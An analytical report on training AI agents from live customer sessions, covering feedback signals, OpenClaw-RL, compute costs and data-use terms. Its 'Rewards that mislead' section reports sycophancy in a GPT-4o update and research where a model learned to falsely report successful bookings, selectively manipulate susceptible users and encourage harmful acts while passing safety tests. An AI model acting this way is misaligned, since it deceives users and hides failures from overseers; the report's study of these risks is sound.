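The one clear decline is the smaller model's loss of 1.2 points in maths and coding. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, mostly improved by small amounts. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the recorded replies lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so imitation does not explain the gains. Qwen3-8B gained less when trained on randomly selected conversations instead of the curated ones, and it lost 0.6 points in maths and coding. These small losses are in the area that matters most for a coding agent, and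 none of the benchmarks in the table tests long tasks.

Follow-ups that change the subject do little harm. When a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 times 4 is, the advantages were close to zero throughout. The method also adapts quickly to a consistent user. In an experiment with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the updated model beat the original in over 85 percent of comparisons after 50 interactions. But it would adapt just as readily to someone steering it towards unsafe behaviour because, as the researchers acknowledge, the method cannot by itself distinguish a benign correction from an adversarial one.

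How a correction is phrased may matter as much as whether it is right. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with different kinds of feedback. The model averaged 35.8 percent correct answers with critiques that repeated its correct steps and repaired the wrong one, 30.6 percent with complete reference solutions, and 19.7 percent with a plain right-or-wrong reward. The reference solutions made even correct steps less likely, because they worded them differently. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain, because the study used 30 test problems and picked the best checkpoint separately for each measure. If the pattern holds in live sessions, a customer who points to the faulty line provides a better training signal than one who pastes in her own rewrite.

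### Tests, error traces and judges

An agent gets many of its results before the user reacts. Each command it runs returns an output, such as a test result or an error trace showing where a program failed. An agent can run dozens of commands in one session, and the developer pays nothing for those that run on the customer's machine. Passing tests can earn a reward without anyone judging the work, but tests check only what their author thought of.

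Some products have other measurable outcomes, such as purchases. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns to give a higher rank to the item a customer eventually bought. In a second task, the agent learns from the customer's next message how it should have answered the previous one.

A language model can act as a judge and score sessions that lack a clear outcome. If a customer asks the same question again in different words, no log entry marks the first answer as a failure, but the judge can recognise the failure. The judge requires additional compute and makes mistakes.

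### OpenClaw-RL

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these signals in one open-source system, named after OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own devices. The system has four parts that work independently. The environment server provides the agent's surroundings, which for a personal agent is the user's device. The serving engine runs the current model and answers requests. A separate server hosts the judge, and a trainer computes the new weights.

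None of the four waits for another. While the model answers one request, the judge can score an earlier reply and the trainer can work on an update. The trainer sends new weights to the serving engine only at fixed boundaries, so users never get a mixture of versions. From the outside, the agent behaves like an ordinary service.

The software labels each request with its session and determines whether to train on it. The agent's main replies and tool results become training samples, but auxiliary requests, such as those to organise the agent's memory, do not. Each new main request also contains the user message or tool output that followed the agent's previous action, and the judge uses this reaction to score that action.

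The system queries the judge several times to produce the score. Each query returns +1, 0 or −1, and the majority vote becomes the reward. For example, if the user complains about the order of the months and five queries return −1, −1, 0, −1 and +1, the reward for the edit is −1.

The judge also decides whether the reaction contains a usable correction. If it does, the judge condenses the correction into a short hint, such as an instruction to put the month before the day. The current model, with the hint in its prompt, then acts as the teacher. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar method, but their model reads the user's message directly. If the user only says thanks, the judge produces a vote but no hint.

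A poor hint can change the teacher's probabilities so much that training becomes unstable. The system therefore compares several candidate hints and picks the one for which the teacher's four most probable tokens overlap most with the student's top four. It also caps the difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities for each token, which limits how far a single correction can move the student.

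The votes and hints enter one loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = w₁ · L(votes) + w₂ · L(hints)

The first term is a PPO-style loss based on the reward, and the second measures how far the model is from the hinted teacher. Both weights are 1 by default. Every scored turn has a vote, but it is a single number for the whole turn. Hints are rarer but guide each token separately.

In the experiments with personal agents, a language model simulated all the users. It played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who each gave the agent tasks based on school maths problems. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, without bold type or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted friendly phrases. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the agent to satisfy a user's preference in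 its first reply three times in a row. They compared their system with Mem0 and Cognee, two methods that store information about users for later prompts and leave the model's weights unchanged.

| Method | Sessions needed, all three users together | Sessions needed, each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
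| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Changing the weights worked better than using memory only when the users shared a model. When the agent learned from each user separately, the difference almost disappeared, and for the student, Mem0 needed 13.4 sessions against 19.2 for weight training. A developer who only wants to personalise an assistant may therefore gain little from live training, although the memory methods make every prompt longer. The averages come from five runs. A user could have stated any of the three preferences in one sentence, so the experiment shows that the loop works, but not that it can teach an agent harder tasks.

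Wang and colleagues also trained general agents to use a terminal, operate a graphical interface, repair software and call tools. These agents had no users, real or simulated. They worked in up to 128 cloud environments at a time and made eight attempts at each task. In two of the settings, the researchers compared rewarding only the final result with adding the judge's score for each step. Adding step scores raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for the tool-calling agent, tested on competition maths, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for the graphical-interface agent, tested on tasks from its training set. A developer could connect OpenClaw-RL to paying customers, but the evidence that it trains capable agents comes from the simulated environments that live training is supposed to replace.

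### Rewards that mislead

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It began to roll the update back on 28 April because the model had become too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

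Adding a reward based on user ratings can train a model towards flattery even when the main reward is higher for honest answers. Suppose the main reward is 0.1 points higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, while user ratings are 0.4 points higher for the flattering answer. If the ratings have more than a quarter of the main reward's weight, the flattering answer gets the higher total.

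OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for deployment measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the user data. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when evaluations and user tests look good. OpenAI's explanation, which it called an early assessment, doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

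Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported much worse behaviour in simulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and repeatedly updated it on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them.

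The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. A developer could easily miss this, since a random sample of 50 conversations has a more than one-in-three chance of including no susceptible users.

Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a judge to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

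These experiments show what training can produce if some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real customers would reward it. The researchers chose how the simulated users reacted, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The booking task makes the weakest assumption about users, because anyone who can't see what an agent did may reward a false report of success. Users could likewise reward a coding agent that falsely reports passing tests.

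Later work found that real users like sycophantic answers too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Training on user feedback can therefore make models more sycophantic. Nie and colleagues cite the ChatGPT episode among their reasons for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning.

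### Whether real users expose cheating

Cursor responds to this worry by arguing that real users are harder to cheat than a simulation. Jackson and colleagues treat each reward hack as a bug report that helps them repair the training system.

Simulated users cause problems of their own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on tasks in which a simulated user withheld information until the agent asked for it. The agent then began to ask needless questions in unrelated conversations. The developers had to add two graders, one to penalise unnecessary content such as these questions and one to penalise asking for clarification or refusing when the model should have answered.

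Live use can also expose a flaw in a learned reward. For the twelfth version of Meta's character model, the reward model scored the new replies above the old ones on 70.7 percent of prompts from user traffic, an unusually high win rate. But when users were given that version, activity per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model too hard to raise its reward scores, and afterwards tried to keep the win rate below 65 percent.

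The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) directly compares two kinds of reward for training a video recommender. Training on users' actual reactions raised watch time by 0.610 percent, while training on a reward model's predictions of those reactions raised it by 0.537 percent. The difference is small, and watch time is a simpler goal than working software, but the result supports the view that real reactions can be a better reward than predicted ones.

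The GPT-4o episode shows the limits of this defence. Users' ratings helped cause the sycophancy that people later objected to, and the users in the small test didn't expose it. OpenAI recognised the problem only after the full release, from two days of wider use and its own internal signals.

Users are most useful as a check when a failure becomes obvious before the developer computes the reward. A programmer whose build breaks will probably complain within minutes. A traveller with a false booking confirmation may give a thumbs-up today and discover the error at the airport, long after the next model update. A security hole in working code may never lead to a complaint.

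As an agent grows more autonomous, the user sees and approves fewer of its steps. A developer who wanted to turn a supervised coding assistant into an independent agent would therefore probably have to rely less on users' reactions and more on tests and judge models. Tests can run on the customer's machine, but judge models have to run on chips whose use somebody must account for.

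## What compute the loop adds

Patel and AJ (2025) write in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that startups with user data can train custom models without large compute budgets for generating data. Training on live sessions still adds compute, because the update alone takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating the same text.

### Counting the operations

To process one token, a chip multiplies each active parameter (a weight used for that token) by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. At two operations per parameter, a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters.

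An update starts with another forward pass over the same text. The backward pass then calculates how changes in each layer's weights and input would affect the loss. The layer before it needs the result for the input to do its own calculation. Both calculations take one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token and the whole update about 6N.

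Composer 2.5 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Processing a token therefore takes about 64 billion FLOP, and training on one takes about 192 billion. Both figures are somewhat low for long sessions because they leave out the compute needed to compare each token with all the earlier ones.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) puts the two estimates together for one step of reinforcement learning:

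FLOP = 2N × (tokens sampled) + 6N × (tokens used in the update)

If the developer trains once on every token it samples, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 FLOP, or 25 percent. If it trains on only a fraction f of them, generation's share rises to 1/(1 + 3f). For example, a developer might generate eight answers to each prompt and train only on the best one. For each token it trains on, it then uses 16N FLOP for generation and 6N for training, so generation's share is about 73 percent.

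Generation's share of compute varies between training runs. When a group of attempts at the same task all get the same score, each score equals the average, so the group has no effect on the weights. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and generates replacements. In the experiments of *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), DAPO generated three times as many rollouts as GRPO for a training batch of the same size, which makes generation half of the total compute. Some developers run every episode through a frozen reference model to keep the new weights from drifting too far. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts another 2N for this, which raises the total from 8N to 10N and lowers generation's share to 20 percent.

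Live sessions remove only the generation term, so in the simplest case the developer uses 6N FLOPs per token instead of 8N. That reduction disappears if live training needs at least a third more tokens to teach the model the same thing, and it may well need more. In the earlier example of easy and hard requests, single attempts required almost three times as many episodes as repeated ones. The updates would then take about 17N FLOPs for every 8N in simulation. A developer with a good model of each request's difficulty would do better, but the reduction from live sessions is small enough for noisier feedback to cancel it.

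### Why live sessions save more chip time

The saving in chip time is much larger, because chips generate text inefficiently. A model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch the weights and a cache of intermediate results for the earlier tokens from memory. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on the speed of rollouts. During an update the whole text already exists, so the chip can fetch the weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens together.

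Chips also lose time waiting for the longest answers. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that in one batch of answers from a model with 8 billion parameters, half finished within 10 seconds and 99 percent within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. In synchronous training, the update can't begin until that last answer is complete. A service with many customers has less of this problem because it can give a free chip another customer's request.

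Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, timed the training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 chips. Rollouts took 72 percent of the time on maths tasks, 66 percent on code and 71 percent on tasks scored by a judge, while updates took 21 to 23 percent. If the maths run trained once on each token, its rollouts used about a quarter of the FLOP, so each rollout FLOP took roughly nine times as long as an update FLOP.

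Other measurements of synchronous training are similar or somewhat lower. *EfficientRollout* reports that rollouts take an average of 64 percent of training time for a 7-billion-parameter model. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier results of 70, 85 and over 90 percent, but measured only 49 percent on requests from a production service. Their figure rose to 58 percent when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. Engineers who study rollouts usually want to speed them up, so they may choose workloads in which rollouts are the bottleneck. For a product with short answers, about half is probably a better guess than 90 percent.

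Rollouts also got most of the hardware in three runs that generated and trained simultaneously on separate chips. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with 16 chips for rollouts and 8 for training. At its largest configuration, Beam's training used 8,576 chips for rollouts and 1,920 for updates, so rollouts had 82 percent of the hardware. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025) used 20 machines for rollouts and 8 for updates, and the 8 update machines spent three quarters of their time waiting for data.

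Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the electricity used to train the same Olmo model. Generating rollouts used 87 percent of the energy in the training stages specific to the reasoning model. The chips generating rollouts drew about 600 watts each, while the training chips were mostly idle and drew only 130 to 220. By this measure, replacing generated rollouts with live sessions would remove most of the energy used in those stages.

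In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues write that sampling usually dominates the cost of reinforcement learning and that developers typically train on all the data they collect. By the 2N and 6N estimates, these statements can't both be true if cost means FLOP, but they can if it means chip time.

Noisier feedback also reduces the saving in time less than the saving in FLOP. Suppose a full step in simulation in Gao and colleagues' maths run lasts 100 minutes, of which scoring takes 5 and updating 23. If live training needs 2.8 times as many episodes, scoring and updating take about 78 minutes on the same chips. The developer still saves more than a fifth of the chip time, although live training performs about twice as many operations than simulation would.

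### Scoring and rereading

The compute needed for scoring depends mostly on the source of the reward. A program can look up a recorded click or a test result without running a language model. A reward model makes one forward pass and returns a number, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats the time this takes as negligible. A judge that writes out its reasoning takes longer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, scoring took 7 percent of each step with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 13 percent for code.

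In an unusual case, scoring took far longer than the update. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trained a small model to suggest ideas to a larger one, which then tried to solve the problem. Scoring a suggestion meant having the larger model write out answers and then judging them. In a step of about 413 seconds, writing the answers took 300 seconds, judging them took 85, and updating the small model took 10. Live sessions would avoid much of this computation if the customer's own work showed whether a suggestion had helped. A developer who had to rerun sessions to score them would lose most of that advantage.

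Suppose a session contains 30,000 tokens, and a judge of the same size as the agent reads it and votes five times, writing 500 tokens per vote. If the software caches the judge's reading of the session, the judge processes 32,500 tokens at 2N each, or 65,000N. The update takes 180,000N, so judging adds about 36 percent. Without the cache, the judge rereads the session for each vote and uses 305,000N, well over what the update takes. A judge a tenth of the size would reduce either total tenfold.

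Wang and colleagues limited the judge's work in OpenClaw-RL. In their experiments with personal agents, the judge's prompt contains only the agent's reply and the reaction to it, rather than the whole session. They used one vote in most of their experiments with general agents and three for the graphical interface. The tool-calling judge, however, receives the whole history at every step. Beam's developers reduced the judge's work by having it review only rollouts that had passed automatic checks.

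Self-distillation adds a forward pass that reprocesses the reply in hindsight. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, this pass takes about 2N per token, as much as generating the reply did. Using live sessions removes the 2N for generation, but the hindsight pass adds 2N, so the total stays at 8N. The hindsight pass still takes less chip time than generation, because the reply already exists and the chip can process all its tokens together. OpenClaw-RL compares three candidate hints per sample, which requires three such passes and takes 6N, as much as the update.

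Long sessions add training compute that is easy to miss, because the update has to process everything the model had in view, including the customer's files and the output of commands. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) therefore counts only the new tokens for generation but includes the prompt for training. With a 20,000-token prompt already in the cache, generating 1,000 tokens takes 2,000N FLOPs and training on the result takes 126,000N. Generation is then less than 2 percent of the total, so getting it from live sessions hardly changes the FLOP count. If the model has to read the prompt from the beginning, generation's share returns to 25 percent.

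The developer can limit rereading by training on a session as one continuous text. Suppose the 30,000-token session has 30 turns of 1,000 tokens each. Training on it as one text takes 180,000N operations. If the software treats each turn as a separate sample with its full history, it processes 1,000 tokens for the first turn, 2,000 for the second and so on, for a total of 465,000 tokens, and the update takes 15.5 times as much compute. Kleine Buening and colleagues also make a separate sample from each follow-up, but they cut long histories to the last five messages.

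Simulated training also requires processing a lot of input. In Beam's training, new input tokens outnumbered generated tokens for much of the run, even though the cache supplied over 94 percent of the input. In live sessions, customers pay for both the input processing and the generation.

### Tests, new versions and failed experiments

Testing each new version adds little compute. If the developer trains on 5 billion tokens in each cycle and the tests consist of 500 tasks with three attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the tests use 150 million tokens. At 2N per token, that adds about 1 percent to the compute used for the update. Daily A/B tests on customers add even less, because the customers were going to use one version or the other anyway.

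Sending out new weights takes network capacity but very little arithmetic. Beam's system copied them directly from the memory of the training chips to the chips that generated rollouts. But new weights make the cached results for any open session out of date. Beam's system let the model finish its current turn and then recomputed the cache for the whole history. If a developer replaced the weights while 10,000 customers had 50,000-token sessions open, reprocessing those sessions would add about 3 percent to the compute used for an update on 5 billion tokens. The developer could avoid this recomputation by letting open sessions finish on the old version.

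Failed experiments may add much more compute. Morrison and colleagues found that 91 to 93 percent of the compute for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning went to development, including work on reward design, ways of generating rollouts, and settings. If a live loop needed as much experimentation, its total compute would be 11 to 14 times that of the updates that reach customers. This probably overstates the total for an established loop, since a developer that releases a version every few hours can learn a lot from the product. But the first weeks of live training will probably need many updates that never reach customers.

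### What low-rank adapters save

A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model frozen. It adds the product of two thin matrices alongside each large weight matrix. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8, whose thin matrices are eight numbers wide, has 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many.

The compute falls by much less. The chip no longer calculates how each frozen weight should change, which saves 2N per token. But it still has to run the forward pass through the full model and trace the loss back through every layer to reach all the adapters. *DATE-LM* (2025) estimates that this backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) gives the total as 4N + 6N_LoRA, where N_LoRA is the number of weights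 in the adapters. Since the second term is tiny, an update takes about 4N per token instead of 6N.

Adapters can save at most a third of the compute in an update, and training them may take more tokens to reach the same result. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* compared training all the weights of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with training adapters of two sizes. The rank-8 adapter reached the same level with 0.95 times the compute of full training, and the rank-64 adapter with 0.85 times. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences are uncertain.

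*Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found, in a much smaller model, that adapters reduced trainable weights far more than compute. They cut trainable weights by 95 to 99 percent and the compute for the backward pass by 43 to 50 percent. Compute per PPO step fell by only 25 to 30 percent, because PPO makes several forward passes for each backward pass.

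Adapters can also slow down a live loop. In the experiment with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the rank-8 adapter needed 1.56 times as many updates as full training. That may not matter in simulation, since each update takes less compute. In live training, each extra update takes another cycle, so at that ratio 100 five-hour cycles would become 156, adding almost 12 days. Adapters are useful mainly because they need less memory to train and the new weights fit in a small file.

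### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. They assume a model with 32 billion active parameters, the number reported for Composer 2.5, and a developer that trains once on 5 billion tokens in every five-hour cycle. Cursor has said only that a cycle starts with billions of tokens. An update then costs

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, one chip completes about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in five hours, and the update keeps roughly 135 chips running continuously. A year contains 1,752 five-hour cycles, so the updates total about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

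The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | FLOP per cycle | H100 chips, running continuously | FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 135 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 billion tokens per cycle | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 27 | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| Training on one token in eight | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 17 | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| 100 billion active parameters | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 421 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ten-hour cycle, still 5 billion tokens | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 67 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
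| 20 percent utilisation | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 270 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Low-rank adapters | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 90 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| One hindsight pass and one pass by a judge of the same size | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 225 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Every turn a separate sample, 30 turns | 1.5 × 10²² | 2,090 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

The number of tokens is the hardest assumption to check from outside. Total compute is directly proportional to it, and "billions" could mean two billion or fifty billion. In this table, how the software handles long histories affects the total even more, though a developer would have a strong reason to avoid the method that uses the most compute.

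The chip count is an average over the five-hour cycle. If collecting sessions and testing take four of those hours, the developer needs about 675 chips for the one-hour update and could use them for something else the rest of the time. Newer chips would reduce the count without changing the FLOP required.

Simulation would considerably increase the number of chips needed in the base case. If the rollouts took three times as much chip time as the updates, as in Gao and colleagues' measurements, the developer would need about 400 more H100s to generate them. The rollouts would add about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP a year, only a third of what the updates use.

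By the same 6N estimate, Beam's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since its developers trained 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens. A year of live updates in the base case takes half as much. Olmo 3's reasoning model also has 32 billion parameters, and Morrison and colleagues report that its reinforcement learning updates processed about 18.7 billion tokens, fewer than four cycles of live updates would process. The run improved scores on instruction following by 8 to 13 points and on complex reasoning by 5 or 6. A useful amount of reinforcement learning can therefore fit into a day of live updates.

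### Three meanings of “free”

The loop generates text of its own only for judging and testing, so the claim that live episodes are free is close to true if it means that the developer generates no extra text. If sessions in the base case average 30,000 tokens, each cycle has about 167,000 of them. Five votes of 500 tokens on each session would add about 420 million tokens, and the tests described above would add 150 million. Together these equal 11 percent of the text in the sessions.

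The developer has to pay for the updates, so the claim is false if "free" means no extra spending. In the base case, the updates use about 1.2 million chip-hours a year, which cost about $2.4 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. That excludes judging, testing and failed experiments. The expense is minor for a company of Cursor's size, but for a small developer with few customers, the loop may use more compute than serving users does. In OpenClaw-RL's personal-agent setup, only two of the eight chips served users, while four computed updates and the other two ran the judge and calculated the teacher's probabilities. A developer that attracts customers with free or heavily discounted use also pays for the generation.

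"Free" could also mean that the training adds nothing to the developer's record of training compute. Researchers already leave out compute that someone else used to generate training data. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8N per token for answers that a model generates during its own training, but only 6N for recorded answers from another model. This is a sensible way to compare training methods, but it omits the compute used to produce the recorded answers. A developer could apply the same rule to customer sessions and record the compute used to generate them only as customer service.

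The judge and the hindsight pass are harder to classify. Both are used only for training, but they run with fixed weights and look like ordinary inference on a chip. If the developer records them as inference too, the ledger shows 6N of training compute per token, compared with at least 8N for the same training in simulation. That 6N changes the model's weights, so a developer reporting honestly has to include it.

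## How many sessions can be used and what they can teach

The worked example assumed 5 billion tokens of customer sessions every five hours, or 24 billion a day and 720 billion in a thirty-day month. A large AI company processes far more text than that, but its terms of service rule out training on much of it. The remaining sessions may add little to what a model has already learned in simulation.

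### Token volumes

Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products in May 2026. The total was about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. The worked example would need about one in every 4,400 tokens of the May 2026 total.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, also reports how many tokens customers process through its API, which lets their software send requests to Google's models. The figure was more than 16 billion tokens a minute in the first-quarter earnings call (Alphabet, 2026, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*), about 22 billion in July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and nearly 32 billion in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). At the October rate, the API processes about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month.

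Most of these tokens almost certainly don't come from agent rollouts. Google's total covers products such as AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, which had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May. The total probably also includes the text that models read, and agents read the same text many times. In the earlier example of a 30,000-token session with 30 turns, counting the whole history at every turn would give 465,000 tokens.

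Even a tiny share of the total would be enough to train on. If 1 percent of Google's tokens come from agent sessions and the company trains on 1 percent of those, it would train on 320 billion tokens a month. If repeated histories inflate that count as much as in the 30-turn example, about 21 billion tokens of distinct text remain, slightly more than the 18.7 billion processed in the reinforcement learning updates for Olmo 3's reasoning model.

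A single product leaves a much smaller margin. Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, had more than 2.4 million weekly users in July. If each ran five 30,000-token sessions a week, they would produce 360 billion tokens. The worked example would need 168 billion of those, so the loop could run at full size only if users allowed training on at least 47 percent of the sessions.

### Permission to train

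Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used sessions from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans to train AI models unless the user opts out. Copilot Business and Enterprise are exempt, as are repositories that belong to enterprises. Users who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement remain opted out.

GitHub may collect the code and instructions a user sends, the code around the cursor, file names, the structure of the repository, the outputs the user accepts or modifies, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A developer could build both an episode and its reward from this data. The licence described in GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* covers developing, training and improving AI models in general, so it seems to allow reinforcement learning as well as text prediction.

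GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is only stored on its servers. But if a user asks Copilot to work in a private repository, the code Copilot processes becomes part of the session, and GitHub may train on it. An agent that opens forty files to fix a bug could therefore make much of a private repository available for training.

The table compares GitHub's terms with Google's terms for Antigravity and with those in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Data usage* and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

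| Product | Sessions the company may train on | Sessions it does not train on by default |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+, unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | Individual accounts, unless the user opts out | Business, Enterprise and API |
| Claude, including Claude Code (Anthropic) | Free, Pro and Max, if the training setting is on | Team, Enterprise, API, government and other companies' platforms |
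| Antigravity (Google) | Individual use, unless the user changes the setting | Access through Google Workspace or Google Cloud |
| Cursor | Users with Privacy Mode off | Users with Privacy Mode on |

*Antigravity data training opt out*, a thread on Google's developer forum, quotes the passage of the terms that contains the exception for Workspace and Google Cloud. One user there complained that the setting's description didn't make clear whether Google trains on prompts and repository code. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allows the company to use unpaid requests, but not paid ones, to develop its machine learning, and treats all use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as paid for this purpose. A later version of the terms keeps the distinction between paid and unpaid use.

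Cursor turns on Privacy Mode by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. The sessions Cursor uses for live training must therefore come mainly from individuals and from teams that have chosen to share their data.

OpenAI and Anthropic treat feedback differently. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, and the click can serve as the reward. Claude Code sometimes asks how a session is going, but Anthropic records only the rating. If the user then agrees to share the transcript, Anthropic promises not to train on that either.

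Opting out comes too late for sessions that have already changed a model. GitHub stops collecting data only after the opt-out, and OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations. With a five-hour training cycle, a morning session may have influenced the weights by evening.

Under these terms, developers can use individuals' sessions with coding agents and chatbots, some free API use, and whatever businesses choose to share. By default, the terms exclude most of the agents that companies build on an API. These companies can be very large sources of data. Pichai reported that nearly 500 Google Cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026. A trillion tokens would supply the worked example for at most six weeks, or less than three days if repeated histories inflate the count as before. Persuading one big customer to opt in could therefore matter more than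 changing the default for thousands of individuals. Anthropic's Development Partner Program already lets an administrator share a whole organisation's Claude Code sessions.

On-policy training further limits which sessions a developer can use, because they must come from the model it wants to improve. In the Gemini app, free accounts have had only the small Flash-Lite model since 9 October 2026, according to Rijo, and consumers need a paid plan to use the more capable Gemini 4 Argon. Free users' sessions would therefore be on-policy only for Flash-Lite. To train Argon live, Google would need sessions from subscribers, customers who had opted in, or its own employees.

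### Sessions from the developer's own staff

A developer can train on its own employees' work without its customers' permission. GitHub began with sessions from Microsoft employees and reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It gives no figures, and as with Tab, acceptance rates can rise because the model makes fewer suggestions. GitHub says it will add its own employees' sessions.

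Google's staff use AI on a much larger scale. Pichai said that token use by the company's internal developer tools had risen from half a trillion a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May, and that this had created a feedback loop that helped improve Gemini 3.5. He didn't say whether the loop changed the model's weights directly or helped engineers find faults. The worked example needs 24 billion tokens a day, which is 0.8 percent of Google's internal use, or about 12 percent if repeated histories inflate Google's count by the same factor as before.

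Few developers have a workforce like that. A company with 1,000 engineers who each run ten 30,000-token sessions a day would collect 300 million tokens daily. It would need 17 days to collect enough tokens for one five-hour cycle of the worked example, and about two months to collect as many as Olmo 3's reinforcement learning updates used. Staff sessions could therefore support an occasional training run at a medium-sized company, but not a loop that releases several versions a day.

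Employees can also give better feedback than most customers. The developer can ask them to explain a rejection, try the same task again, or check months later whether the code still works. The developer has to pay for the tokens but gets useful work in return. At an AI company, much of that work is AI research and engineering, so training on staff sessions could improve a model's ability to automate AI research, one of the traits the Sanders and Casar bill would ban.

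### Creating ability or refining it

The production results suggest that live training mainly refines an agent. Composer had already learned in simulation to reason and use tools, and in Cursor's A/B test of live training, users' responses to it changed by two or three percent.

But a small average gain can hide a large gain on a few tasks. Suppose 5 percent of requests are long jobs, and the agent's success rate on them rises from 10 to 30 percent but stays the same on everything else. Its overall success rate then rises by only one percentage point. Cursor's gain in persistent edits would also be about one point if users had previously kept half of all edits. Cursor hasn't broken down its results by task length or difficulty, so we can't tell from them whether Composer learned to do anything it had almost never managed before.

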